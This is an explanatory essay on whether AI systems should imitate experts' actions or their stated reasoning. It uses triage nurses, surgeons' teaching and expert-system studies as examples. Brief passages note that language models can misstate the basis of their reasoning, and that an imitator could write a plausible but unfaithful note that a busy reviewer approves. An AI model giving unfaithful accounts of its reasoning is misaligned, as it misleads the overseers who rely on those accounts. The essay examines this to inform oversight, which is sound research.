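# Imitating what experts do versus imitating how they explain it: a comparison for AI alignment

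## What does it mean to copy an expert's actions, or an expert's explanations?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from records of how a skilled person performs it. Engineers use it when good performance is easier to demonstrate than to specify. For the same reason, it is relevant to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people responsible for them intend. Designers do not need a formula for a careful, well-meaning person's values if their system reliably does what that person would do in its place.

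Action imitation trains a system to reproduce an expert's decisions when given the situations in which the expert made them. Explanation imitation trains a system to reproduce the expert's stated reasoning and act on it. The choice between them matters because experts often have tacit knowledge, which shows in their performance but which they cannot fully state. Their actions may reflect that knowledge even when their explanations leave it out. However, an explanation gives other people much more to inspect than a decision alone.

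### Why copy a person at all?

The main alternative to imitation is optimization. Designers specify a reward, a numerical score for how well things are going, and train the system to maximize it. The reward is only a guess at what the designers want. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that if the reward differs from the designers' true aims even rarely, the resulting behavior can be very bad.

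Designers can try to infer the reward from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, but behavior alone does not determine the reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an expert does, because under that reward no action is worse than any other.

An agent can avoid that guess by imitating people. According to the same agenda, an agent that imitates aligned human behavior well enough should itself be aligned. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) states the goal in terms of consequences. While the imitator runs, events should unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, describes the simplest version, a "copycat" that predicts what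 its user would do and then does it. A perfect copycat would not plan to take over the world unless its user would.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) applies this reasoning to the risk of human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that gained control and then accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of any human. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with agents that plan over the long term, which are trained to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Their argument covers only extinction, not ordinary mistakes, and it depends on the imitation being good.

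Christiano challenges that last condition. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials and topples the pile in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can topple them just as the person does. On many natural measures of similarity, the robot's best imitation is to topple the pile every time, because that matches the person in 5% of trials, while the slow, successful stacking the designers want never matches. So a guarantee that holds for perfect copies may not hold even approximately for imperfect ones.

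People also disagree about how capable an imitator can become. In their survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note that designers do not generally intend the learner to outperform its expert. The 2018 agenda treats this as a weakness and doubts that imitation will stay competitive in the long run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that imitation need not keep large models at a human level, because they are trained on almost all written text rather than on one person and can use tools, run fast and operate as many copies. This does not refute Cohen and Hutter, whose argument rests on resemblance rather than limited ability. But no one has a record of what a person would do with a thousand copies of themselves, so resemblance becomes harder to judge.

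In practice, developers combine imitation with optimization. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues describe the leading language models as reward-seeking agents penalized for deviating too far from a purely predictive base model. They find that this penalty is not a reliable safeguard when the base model is a learned imitation of someone trustworthy.

### The triage nurse

An emergency department nurse decides whether each arriving patient may go home. The nurse can explain most decisions by citing temperature and pulse, but sometimes keeps a patient whose readings are normal because "something looks wrong."

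Real nurses describe their work in similar terms. In *Assessments Under Pressure*, an interview study of triage nurses, less experienced nurses typically used step-by-step frameworks. Experienced nurses relied more on overall impressions, including changes in skin color and behavior that they thought structured systems could miss. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, grouped 37 signs behind nurses' worry into 10 indicators, including "knowing without a rationale." Seven of the studies it covered reported that nurses worried before the patient's vital signs got worse. That count doesn't show how often nurses worry about patients who turn out to be fine.

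Some evidence suggests that a patient's appearance carries information that a formal procedure can lose. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* covers 6,383 admissions to a Danish emergency department. A trained nurse sorted patients by urgency with the standard triage tool, and a phlebotomist, who usually draws blood, sorted them after a quick look and a note of the main complaint. The researchers compared how well the two rankings predicted death within 30 days. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking, the tool scored 0.62 and the quick look 0.73. Because a phlebotomist did the looking, the result is better evidence about the limits of that tool than about the intuition of experienced nurses.

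### The two training objectives

Suppose the hospital has records of $N$ patients. For patient $i$, let $s_i$ be the situation, meaning everything on record about the patient when the nurse decided, and let $a_i$ be the action, "home" or "keep." The standard form of action imitation is behavioral cloning, which is supervised learning of a map from situation to action. It fits a policy, a function that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, by solving

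$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \pi_{\theta}(a_i \mid s_i)$$

$\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the model. The term $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability that the policy gives to what the nurse did. If the nurse kept a patient and the policy gave "keep" a probability of 0.9, that patient adds about 0.11 to the total. If the probability was 0.1, the patient adds about 2.30. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the total small, without using the nurse's reasons.

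Explanation imitation needs a third item for each patient, the nurse's reasoning $r_i$. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, give an objective for agents that think and act over many steps. For a single decision it reduces to

$$\min_{\phi,\psi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[-\alpha \log p_{\phi}(r_i \mid s_i)\; -\; \log \pi_{\psi}(a_i \mid s_i, r_i)\Big]$$

The model now has two parts. $p_\phi$ generates reasoning from the situation, and $\pi_\psi$ chooses an action given both the situation and the reasoning. $\phi$ and $\psi$ are their adjustable numbers, and $\alpha$ sets how much matching the nurse's reasoning counts relative to matching the nurse's action. Hu and Clune set $\alpha$ to 2. In their full version, the thought at each step also depends on the assigned mission, the observations so far and the earlier thoughts.

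Once the system is in use, it writes its own reasoning instead of getting $r$ from a nurse, then acts based on both the situation and that reasoning. In a language model, this reasoning is usually a chain of thought, the text the model produces before its answer or action.

An explanation can also be more detailed than anything the expert would normally say. The 2018 agenda, which lists "imitating expert reasoning" as a separate route to alignment, gives the example of estimating how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might break this into the population, the number of pineapples the average Dane eats in a year and how long pineapples stay in storage. A model could learn to ask and answer those smaller questions too. The hope is that people could interpret and trust such a system more easily, though the agenda warns that it may not be economically competitive.

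In the second objective, the action part receives $s_i$ as well as $r_i$, so it can match the nurse's decisions while making little use of the reasoning. Low loss means that the system's explanations and actions resemble the nurse's. It does not establish that the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the factors that produced the decision.

### Three things people call an explanation

The symbol $r$ hides an important choice, because a hospital could collect the nurse's reasoning in several ways.

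It could ask the nurse to think aloud while deciding. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) proposes a model in which people who think aloud report what is in their short-term memory, and doing so may slow them slightly but should not change the course of their thinking. *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) gives the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36, who says things like "carry the 2," "one forty four" and "let's see." It also notes that such records often leave out much of the knowledge and processing behind a successful performance. For think-aloud reports, the case for explanation imitation is that the system learns from pieces of the process that led to the decision. That case is weaker the more the nurse leaves unsaid.

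The hospital could instead ask for reasons afterwards, though these may not describe what produced the decision. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argue that people explaining their own behavior often rely on a theory of what would plausibly cause it rather than a memory of what did. Such explanations are right when the real influence was noticeable and plausible. A nurse who kept a patient because of a fever will probably say so, but one who reacted to something about the patient's face may cite the pulse. Ericsson and Simon expect better reports when the question comes right after a short task, while some of the relevant information is still in memory.

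Ericsson and Simon report that asking people to explain their thinking changes the sequence of their thoughts and mostly improves their performance. A nurse who has to justify each decision while making it may therefore reason more carefully than usual. A system trained on those justifications could learn this better reasoning, but it would no longer be copying how the nurse normally decides.

Finally, the hospital could ask for general rules, such as "keep anyone with a high fever." Ericsson and Simon warn that people who describe their general procedure may draw on ideas about how the task should be done, so their answer may not closely match what they do. This is a serious problem for a psychologist studying nurses, but it matters less to a hospital that wants good decisions, because a rule can be sound even if no nurse consciously applies it. The case for training on rules depends on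 whether they are good and whether they cover the patients who come in.

### What the nurse's records would contain

Suppose a 58-year-old arrives at a hospital with stomach pain, a temperature of 37.4 °C and a pulse of 92. The nurse thinks the patient looks unwell from their coloring and keeps them there. The training data would differ considerably depending on what the hospital collected.

| Type of copying | Training data from this case |
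|---|---|
| Action imitation | Age, complaint, temperature and pulse; action: keep |
| Explanation imitation, think-aloud | The same, plus "temp's fine, pulse okay, don't like that color, no, stay" |
| Explanation imitation, justification | The same, plus "kept for observation, stomach pain with pulse near the top of the normal range" |
| Explanation imitation, rules | "Keep patients above 38.5 °C or with a pulse above 120," which would send this patient home |

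The justification in the table is invented, but nurses have a motive to write that kind of note. In *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement*, an interview study, nurses said they believed in intuition but preferred not to rely on it alone when asking for help. One explained that you can't tell doctors "something's not quite right."

The action record is also incomplete, because it gives the same label, "keep," to this patient and to one with a high fever. Yuan (2026) makes the general point in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that similar actions can come from different reasoning, but this is part of a conceptual proposal, not an experimental finding.

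A larger difficulty is that neither kind of copying can respond to something missing from $s$. A nurse might see 100 patients with the same complaint and identical numbers, and keep 10 of them because of how they look. If the records contain no images, behavioral cloning does best by giving each patient a 10% chance of "keep," and a system that always takes the most likely action would send all 100 home. Explanation imitation would learn to write "don't like that color" for about one such patient in ten, without access to anyone's color. Adding video to the records could help both systems. Action imitation can pick up a judgment the nurse never puts into words only if the input contains the relevant cue.

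### Four tests for comparing the copies

The most basic test is accuracy on familiar cases. Accuracy can mean agreement with the nurse or good outcomes for patients. These can differ, because a system that copies the nurse also copies the nurse's mistakes.

Situations unlike those in the training data, such as treating the first patients with a new disease, are a harder test. Machine learning researchers call them out of distribution. A system that copies actions has only past pairs of situations and decisions to rely on, while one that copies explanations may have learned a reason that still applies, or a rule that no longer does. When decisions come in sequence, errors in copying actions can also compound, because one early mistake can lead the system into situations the expert never encountered.

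An overseer is the person or system responsible for checking an AI's behavior and stopping it if necessary. Oversight concerns what the overseer can learn in time to act. A senior nurse reviewing an action copy sees its answer, "home", and the patient's chart. An explanation copy also gives the nurse its reasoning, which helps only to the extent that it is faithful.

Finally, the two kinds of copy fail differently. A system that copies a doctor's actions might send a gray-faced patient home and leave no sign that it had missed anything. One that copies the doctor's explanations might send the same patient home and write a sensible-sounding note about a normal temperature, and a busy reviewer could easily approve the decision.

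## How much of their own judgment can experts put into words?

A system trained on experts' explanations can learn only what those explanations contain, and experts leave a good deal out. They could report some of it if asked, but they can't put the rest into words. Better interviewing helps only with the first kind of omission, so a developer who wants to copy an expert needs to know which kind is involved.

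### Unsaid knowledge and inaccessible knowledge

Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argued that there are things "we know but cannot tell." He gave the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how and may even be completely wrong about how they do it. People also recognize a familiar face at a glance, though almost any description they could give of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis was similar, because students can't use a textbook's list of a disease's symptoms until they have practiced at the bedside.

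Polanyi's explanation is based on the difference between what people attend to and what they rely on. A blind person exploring with a stick attends to the objects at its tip and relies on the jerks of the handle against the palm. People can say what they are attending to, but they are often unsure what they are relying on. Similarly, a triage nurse might attend to the fact that a patient is unwell while relying on the patient's color, posture and breathing.

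Some of the cues people rely on are harder to notice than others. In one experiment Polanyi describes, people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel. In another, people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They began to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when the experimenters asked. Polanyi adds that people in such experiments could readily notice the cues once someone had identified them, so his "cannot tell" includes some things that people could tell with a little help.

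Other knowledge goes unsaid only because nobody has asked for it. Hoffman (2005), in *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking toward downtown and counting the visible floors of the buildings. If the 10th floor was still invisible at 10 a.m., pilots would not take off until after lunch. The rule was valuable but unlikely to appear in an official procedure, though the forecaster had no trouble stating it to an interviewer.

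Ericsson and Simon, who defend the use of verbal reports in psychology, accept that people can't report some of what they know, and they explain how practice can cause this. A beginner works through a task in steps, and each step passes through short-term memory, where the beginner can report it. With enough practice, the steps run automatically and leave only their result in short-term memory. Ericsson and Simon compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run faster but leaves fewer intermediate results to inspect. A beginner can therefore sometimes report a step that an expert can't. This is awkward for explanation imitation, because the people whose judgment is most worth copying may be the least able to explain its routine parts.

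### What surgeons leave out when they teach

Surgery is well suited to measuring these gaps because researchers can break an operation into steps and count them. They do this with cognitive task analysis, a family of structured interviews for drawing out the decisions and cues behind skilled work. In one version that Hoffman describes, the interviewer asks the expert to walk through a recent case and builds a timeline of it. They then review the timeline together, and the interviewer asks what information the expert needed at each point and where it came from. The interviewer also asks directly about intuition, for example whether the expert's judgment ever conflicted with the data.

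For *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three expert surgeons teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They then interviewed these surgeons and three others to draw up a "gold standard" list of 46 steps. While teaching, the surgeons left out on average 71% of the clinical knowledge steps (10 of 14), 51% of the action steps (14 of 27) and 73% of the decision steps (3.6 of 5). They explained how to perform an action, rather than just naming it, for only 13% of the action steps.

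Over the whole list, that means they mentioned about 40% of the steps. In the interviews, surgeons described 44% without prompting and 66% after the interviewers prompted them. So surgeons could put a good part of the missing knowledge into words when prompted, but the average account still lacked a third of the steps.

How researchers build such a list affects what the percentages mean. *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy* (Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues, 2011) describes the process for the same operation. The researchers interviewed six trauma surgeons separately, wrote up each surgeon's version, had each surgeon correct it, merged the results into one document and sent that back to all six. A list made this way contains only what at least one surgeon could put into words. It would miss any knowledge that none of them could express,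 like the knowledge that keeps Polanyi's cyclist upright, and no one could count that knowledge as an omission.

The percentages may also be too high, because surgeons don't all operate the same way, and one who never mentions a step that a colleague describes may not perform it. The 2014 figures are best read as the difference between what one expert says while teaching and what a group of experts can say when questioned.

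Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) reported results for each surgeon in an earlier study, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*. They filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible, partly so that no one would leave out details to make things easier for a beginner. They then interviewed the surgeons about the recordings, used the interviews to write a 26-step checklist and a list of critical decisions, and scored the teaching against both.

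| | Steps: said what to do | Steps: said how to do it | Critical decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

The decisions on the list include how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. Someone building a surgical AI would want to capture judgments like these more than almost anything else. All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers, yet even the most thorough of them described fewer than half of the decisions on the list.

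Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that their study had only three surgeons and one analyst, and that they relied on experts at their own institution because they found no established standard for the procedure. The study is also not a clean test of thinking aloud as Ericsson and Simon understand it, because the surgeons were explaining themselves to a learner. Putting thoughts into a form that someone else can follow takes extra mental work.

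*Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) cites earlier research as showing that surgeons recalling a procedure unaided omitted almost 70% of what novices need. But the abstract of that research, *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, describes structured interviews as about 70% more complete than unaided recall. That would mean unaided recall captured roughly 59% of what the interviews did and missed about 41%, which is still a large gap.

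Morozova and colleagues interviewed four transplant surgeons. The surgeons sometimes struggled to recall specific cases, because the ones in which their expertise had prevented a complication had not been memorable. A hospital that collects explanations afterwards may therefore get the least detail about the decisions that went best.

The knowledge that interviewers draw out of experts seems to help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and residents to either a course based on their interviews with surgeons or the usual course. On a 19-point checklist of the airway operation, the interview-based group averaged 17.75 and the usual group 15.14, though their scores on a written test did not differ significantly. The comparison was somewhat biased toward the new course, because the checklist came from the same interviews as the teaching materials and the instructor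 was one of the surgeons interviewed. Still, the result is a small piece of evidence that learners do better when given fuller reasons, as explanation imitation assumes.

But collecting fuller reasons takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours for each hour of focused expertise, according to Sullivan and colleagues. A hospital that already records its nurses' decisions can get training data for action imitation with almost no extra work.

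### Do people know why they chose?

A careful reader might notice when an explanation leaves something out, but a mistaken reason is harder to catch because it looks just like a correct one. Nisbett and Wilson demonstrated this by asking 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality, and then why. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

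Forgetting doesn't explain such mistakes. In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean-moon," and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing pairs like this doubled the rate at which students gave related answers, such as "Tide," from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

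Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Their experiments show that people can sincerely misreport their reasons, but not how often a nurse or a surgeon does so at work.

Choice-blindness experiments, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues introduced in 2005, illustrate the same point more vividly. A participant looks at two photographs of faces and picks the more attractive one. The experimenter then uses sleight of hand to give the participant the other photograph and asks for an explanation of the choice. Participants missed most of the swaps, and many explained a choice they had never made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, which can't have been a reason for their original decision.

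Ericsson and Simon reply that people guess when researchers ask the wrong question or ask it at the wrong time. For example, participants in one experiment were asked why they supposed they had accepted more electric shock than average. They had never compared themselves with the average, so they had no memory of doing so to report. In other experiments, the question came too late or asked for a summary of many trials. Reports that people give while they work are much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, participants said where they would put each card, and they put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials. However, those participants were consciously applying a simple rule, which is the easiest kind of thinking to report.

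In a classic 1931 experiment that both sides discuss, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Most people then thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third of them mentioned the hint, even under persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson doubt that even these reports reflected real insight, because some participants had first seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one. Ericsson and Simon stress that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it had come up with the idea all at once and had no intermediate steps to remember.

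The two papers agree on a lot, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats them as typical of the polarized positions on introspection. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are paying attention to, what they plan to do and what intermediate results they have reached, and Ericsson and Simon say that people can report these things. They disagree mainly about whether people can observe the process that connects one such result to the next. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson concluded in 2002 that his and Nisbett's 1977 claims had gone too far. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, went further and argued that psychologists had greatly exaggerated the role of unconscious processes in people's choices.

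The dispute gives anyone collecting training data a reason to prefer think-aloud records to later justifications, but think-aloud records can leave things out. Ericsson and Simon quote an older remark that such a record is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains." If a nurse says "don't like that color" while looking at a patient, the nurse was probably thinking about the color. The patient's breathing may also have mattered, even if the nurse didn't mention it. A model trained on the record would learn about the color and could easily learn, wrongly, that breathing is irrelevant. Language models can also misstate the basis of their own reasoning when they write it out, but that is a separate problem from errors in the explanations of the experts they learned from.

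### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Asking experts for their reasons may also change their decisions. Polanyi thought that people who focus entirely on the parts of a skill can no longer perform it, just as a batter who looks at the bat misses the ball.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested a version of this idea for judgments of taste. In their first study, 49 college students rated strawberry jams that trained experts had also rated. According to *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an MIT Press Reader excerpt from a later book by Newell and Shanks, half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each of five jams, while the others wrote about how they had chosen their university major. The excerpt reports a correlation with the experts' rankings of 0.11 for the students who gave reasons for their jam preferences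 and 0.55 for those who did not, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. In a second study, 243 students considered college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons again agreed less with expert opinion.

One proposed explanation is that people who search for reasons find reasons that are easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then give them too much weight. Some of the same researchers later found that people who had thought about their reasons could end up less satisfied with what they had chosen (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993). The researchers acknowledge, though, that a change of mind is not in itself a bad thing.

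Newell and Shanks are not convinced that thinking about their reasons made the students agree less with the experts. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have been relying on muddled memories. In an early version of the experiment, students who gave their reasons straight after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but there were only five of them. Newell and Shanks also point out that the trained tasters had a vocabulary for jam that the students lacked. That suggests the narrower conclusion that giving reasons harms judgment most in people who don't have the right words.

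Direct replications of the jam study are hard to find. Researchers have tested a related claim much more, that people choose better among complicated options after a few minutes of distraction than after careful thought. In an early experiment, 60% of participants picked the best of four imaginary cars after solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had spent the time deliberating. The effect has not replicated well. *Are complex decisions better left to the unconscious?* reports a series of experiments in which distraction brought no improvement. Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012), in *The unconscious thought advantage*, looked for the conditions under which the effect appears and mostly found further failures to replicate it. In the largest test that Newell and Shanks describe, with almost 400 participants, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had deliberated.

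These failures undermine the advice to stop thinking about hard choices. They are not evidence about whether writing down reasons distorts a judgment, because the experiments did not ask for written reasons. The evidence that it does still comes from a handful of studies of students' preferences, mostly from one research group. Ericsson and Simon, by contrast, found that people who explain their thinking while solving problems mostly do better. Both results may be right, because the steps of a puzzle are easier to put into words than the taste of jam. Triage involves both kinds of judgment.

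That uncertainty is another reason for a hospital to have the nurse think aloud without asking for justifications, even if the record has more gaps.

### When a wordless judgment deserves trust

An expert's inability to explain a judgment is no reason to copy it, because some judgments that people can't explain are worthless. Polanyi's examples are nearly all successes, such as the cyclist who stays up and the friend who recognizes a face. But Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers consistently preferred stockings on the right without knowing it, and that preference had nothing to do with quality. A model trained to copy their choices would learn to pick the right-hand pair.

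In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agree that whether an expert's intuition can be trusted depends on whether the environment is regular enough to predict and whether the expert has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. Learning them takes long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. The expert's own confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is sound. Kahneman and Klein reached this agreement from rival traditions. Kahneman's had documented how biased and overconfident professional judgment can be, while Klein's had studied how well experienced people perform in the field.

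By their account, medicine and firefighting are fairly predictable environments, while the future prices of individual stocks and long-range political events are close to unpredictable. People can still learn a skill that involves chance. Poker players face a lot of uncertainty, but the best moves reliably improve their odds, so players can learn those moves. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that the two conditions are linked, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is itself predictable. Someone who has picked stocks for 30 years may therefore have learned very little from the practice.

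An overseer can apply this test without the expert's explanation, since it concerns the job and its history. The test can also give different results for different parts of the same job. A triage nurse may see within hours whether a patient who was kept got worse, but may never hear what happened to a patient who was sent home. The nurse could therefore have a well-trained sense of who is about to deteriorate and a poorly trained sense of who can safely leave, and feel equally sure of both.

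That affects what the hospital should copy. For the first kind of decision, it has good reason to train on what the nurse does, especially when the nurse decides by a patient's appearance and can't describe it. In other fields, researchers have found that rules learned from an expert's cases can outperform the rules the expert states. For the second kind, copying the nurse's actions may preserve mistakes that no one has corrected. If the nurse gives a reason, even an incomplete one, a colleague can question it. But the hospital would probably gain more by phoning the patients it sent home, so that the nurse learns what happened to them and the training data includes it.

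## Do an expert's cases or an expert's stated rules reproduce the judgment better?

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers built expert systems, programs that give advice by applying rules taken from specialists. They usually got the rules by interviewing the specialists. Lavrac and Mozetic's *Methods for Knowledge Acquisition and Refinement in Second Generation Expert Systems* describes this as converting know-how into "say-how." Interviewing was slow and difficult. The alternative was induction, where a program derives rules from cases that specialists have already decided. A few researchers tried both methods on the same task, and their results are the most direct evidence on whether experts' decisions or their stated rules reproduce their judgment better.

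### The soybean experiment

Ryszard Michalski and R. L. Chilausky published the best-known comparison, on soybean diseases, in 1980. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes PLANT/ds, a program that contained both rules stated by experts and rules derived from cases. A grower answers questions about a sick plant, and the program suggests a diagnosis. It describes each plant using up to 41 features, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves.

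The researchers wrote one set of rules in a formal notation, based on plant pathologists' descriptions of how they make their diagnoses. A learning program derived the other set from a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. The researchers then tested both sets on 340 cases.

| | Rules the pathologists stated | Rules induced from cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease listed first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
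| Correct disease anywhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The stated rules failed to put the right disease first in about 96 of the 340 cases, compared with about 8 for the induced rules. But in about 85 of those 96, the right disease was still on the list. The pathologists' rules were good at narrowing the possibilities to about three diseases and much worse at choosing among them. This suggests the pathologists were better at saying which symptoms point to a disease than at saying how much each symptom should count.

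### How a stated rule gets its score

In an example from the 1983 report, a soybean plant has mildew on the upper surface of its leaves. It is August, and rainfall and temperature are normal. The program has to weigh this evidence to choose between powdery mildew and downy mildew.

The stated rule for powdery mildew has three important conditions: the month is August or September, the leaves are abnormal and the mildew is on their upper surface. The plant meets all three, so this part of the rule scores 1. There are also two confirming conditions, low rainfall and a temperature that is at least normal. The plant meets only one of them, so this part scores 0.5. The important part counts for 80% of the total and the confirming part for 20%:

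$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$$

The rule for downy mildew has a longer list of important conditions. The plant meets all but one of them, because the mildew should be on the underside of the leaves, and this part scores 0.86. It also shows one of the two confirming signs:

$$0.8 \times 0.86 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.79$$

The program lists diseases that score above 0.65 and within 0.2 of the best score, so it suggests powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative. If the mildew were on the underside, powdery mildew would score 0.64 and drop off the list, while downy mildew would score 0.9.

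The side of the leaf separates the two diseases here, but the downy mildew rule gives it no more weight than whether the stem is normal. The pathologists were only partly responsible for that equal weighting. They said which symptoms were important and which only confirmed a diagnosis, but Michalski and colleagues assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and averaged the conditions within each part because that worked best in their tests. Some of the ranking errors may therefore come from the scoring rather than from what the pathologists said.

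### How much the experts helped the learner

The learning program also started with knowledge that researchers had obtained from experts, as Ben-David and Mandel (1995) point out in *Classification Accuracy*. That help included the list of features. The team, which included plant pathologists, chose features that were relevant to diagnosis and that a grower could report without a microscope, so the program never had to discover that yellow halos around leaf spots are worth recording. The experiment is good evidence that a program can learn from cases how to weigh features once experts have said what to look at, but it doesn't show that a program could do without that guidance.

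There are also doubts about the data. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) passes on notes by Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham, who tried to check the experiment using a copy of the data from a public archive and could not reproduce the published results for the stated rules. The archive's copy differed from the original and contained contradictions, such as 144 plants whose stems were recorded as both normal and fallen over.

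Edwards found a problem in the stated rules too. The rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten cases of the disease in the archive's copy of the data had above-normal rainfall. Perhaps a pathologist was mistaken or someone reversed the inequality sign. A learner that sees the cases would not make this error, but someone who reads only the rule could easily miss it. Still, ten cases are far too few to explain the whole gap between the two sets of rules.

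Induction also did fairly well in medicine. Lavrac and Mozetic report that two learning programs were right 72% and 68% of the time on records of breast cancer patients, compared with 64% for five specialists. For locating a primary tumor, the programs scored 46% and 41%, and four specialists scored 42%. These results compare the programs with the specialists' own decisions, not with rules the specialists had stated.

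### Students who wrote rules for their own grades

In the soybean experiment, researchers put the experts' knowledge into rules. Ben-David and Mandel instead asked people to write their own. They gave business students 100 imaginary lecturers, each rated from 0 to 4 on four qualities, including teaching method and the ability to interest students. The students gave each lecturer an overall grade on the same scale, then wrote if-then rules meant to reproduce their grades.

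Grading took most students less than 20 minutes, and writing the rules took most of them over an hour. Of the 39 who did the grading, only 14 finished their rules to their own satisfaction. For each of those 14, the researchers trained several models on 70% of the student's grades and used the rest to test both the models and the student's rules. They measured the mean squared error, in which an error of one point counts as 1 and an error of two points counts as 4.

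| Method of predicting a student's grades | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Linear regression | 0.533 |
| OLM, a learner that respects the order of the ratings | 0.551 |
| The student's own rules | 1.269 |

The neural network predicted the grades better than the student's own rules did for all 14 students, and regression did so for 13 of them. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so predicting the average grade for every lecturer would have given an error of about 0.98, which is lower than the average error of the students' rules. One likely reason is poor coverage, since a typical student wrote about 13 rules for 625 possible combinations of ratings.

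Ben-David and Mandel caution that the students had plenty of experience rating lecturers but were not experienced decision-makers, and that they had little reason to work hard on their rules because the lecturers were imaginary. The students' first drafts also counted as final, whereas the builders of an expert system revise its rules over a long period. The result therefore probably exaggerates how badly a practiced professional would do.

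Revising the rules would help, but it also blurs the comparison. Lavrac and Mozetic describe development as a cycle in which people compare the program's answers with the expert's and correct the rules where the answers differ. After this, some of the rules' accuracy comes from the expert's cases.

### When a model of the expert beats the expert

Psychologists were fitting models to experts' decisions long before this. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces the idea back at least to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later the US vice president, suggested using linear models to find out what corn judges had in mind. A researcher collects an expert's ratings of many cases and finds the weighted sum of the available information, or cues, that best predicts those ratings, which is behavioral cloning with a very simple policy.

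Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found that such a crude copy usually did better than the expert. In data from an earlier study, 29 clinical psychologists had judged from the results of a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The average psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the average model's had a correlation of 0.31. The model did better than its own psychologist in 86% of the comparisons. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the others, the models still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

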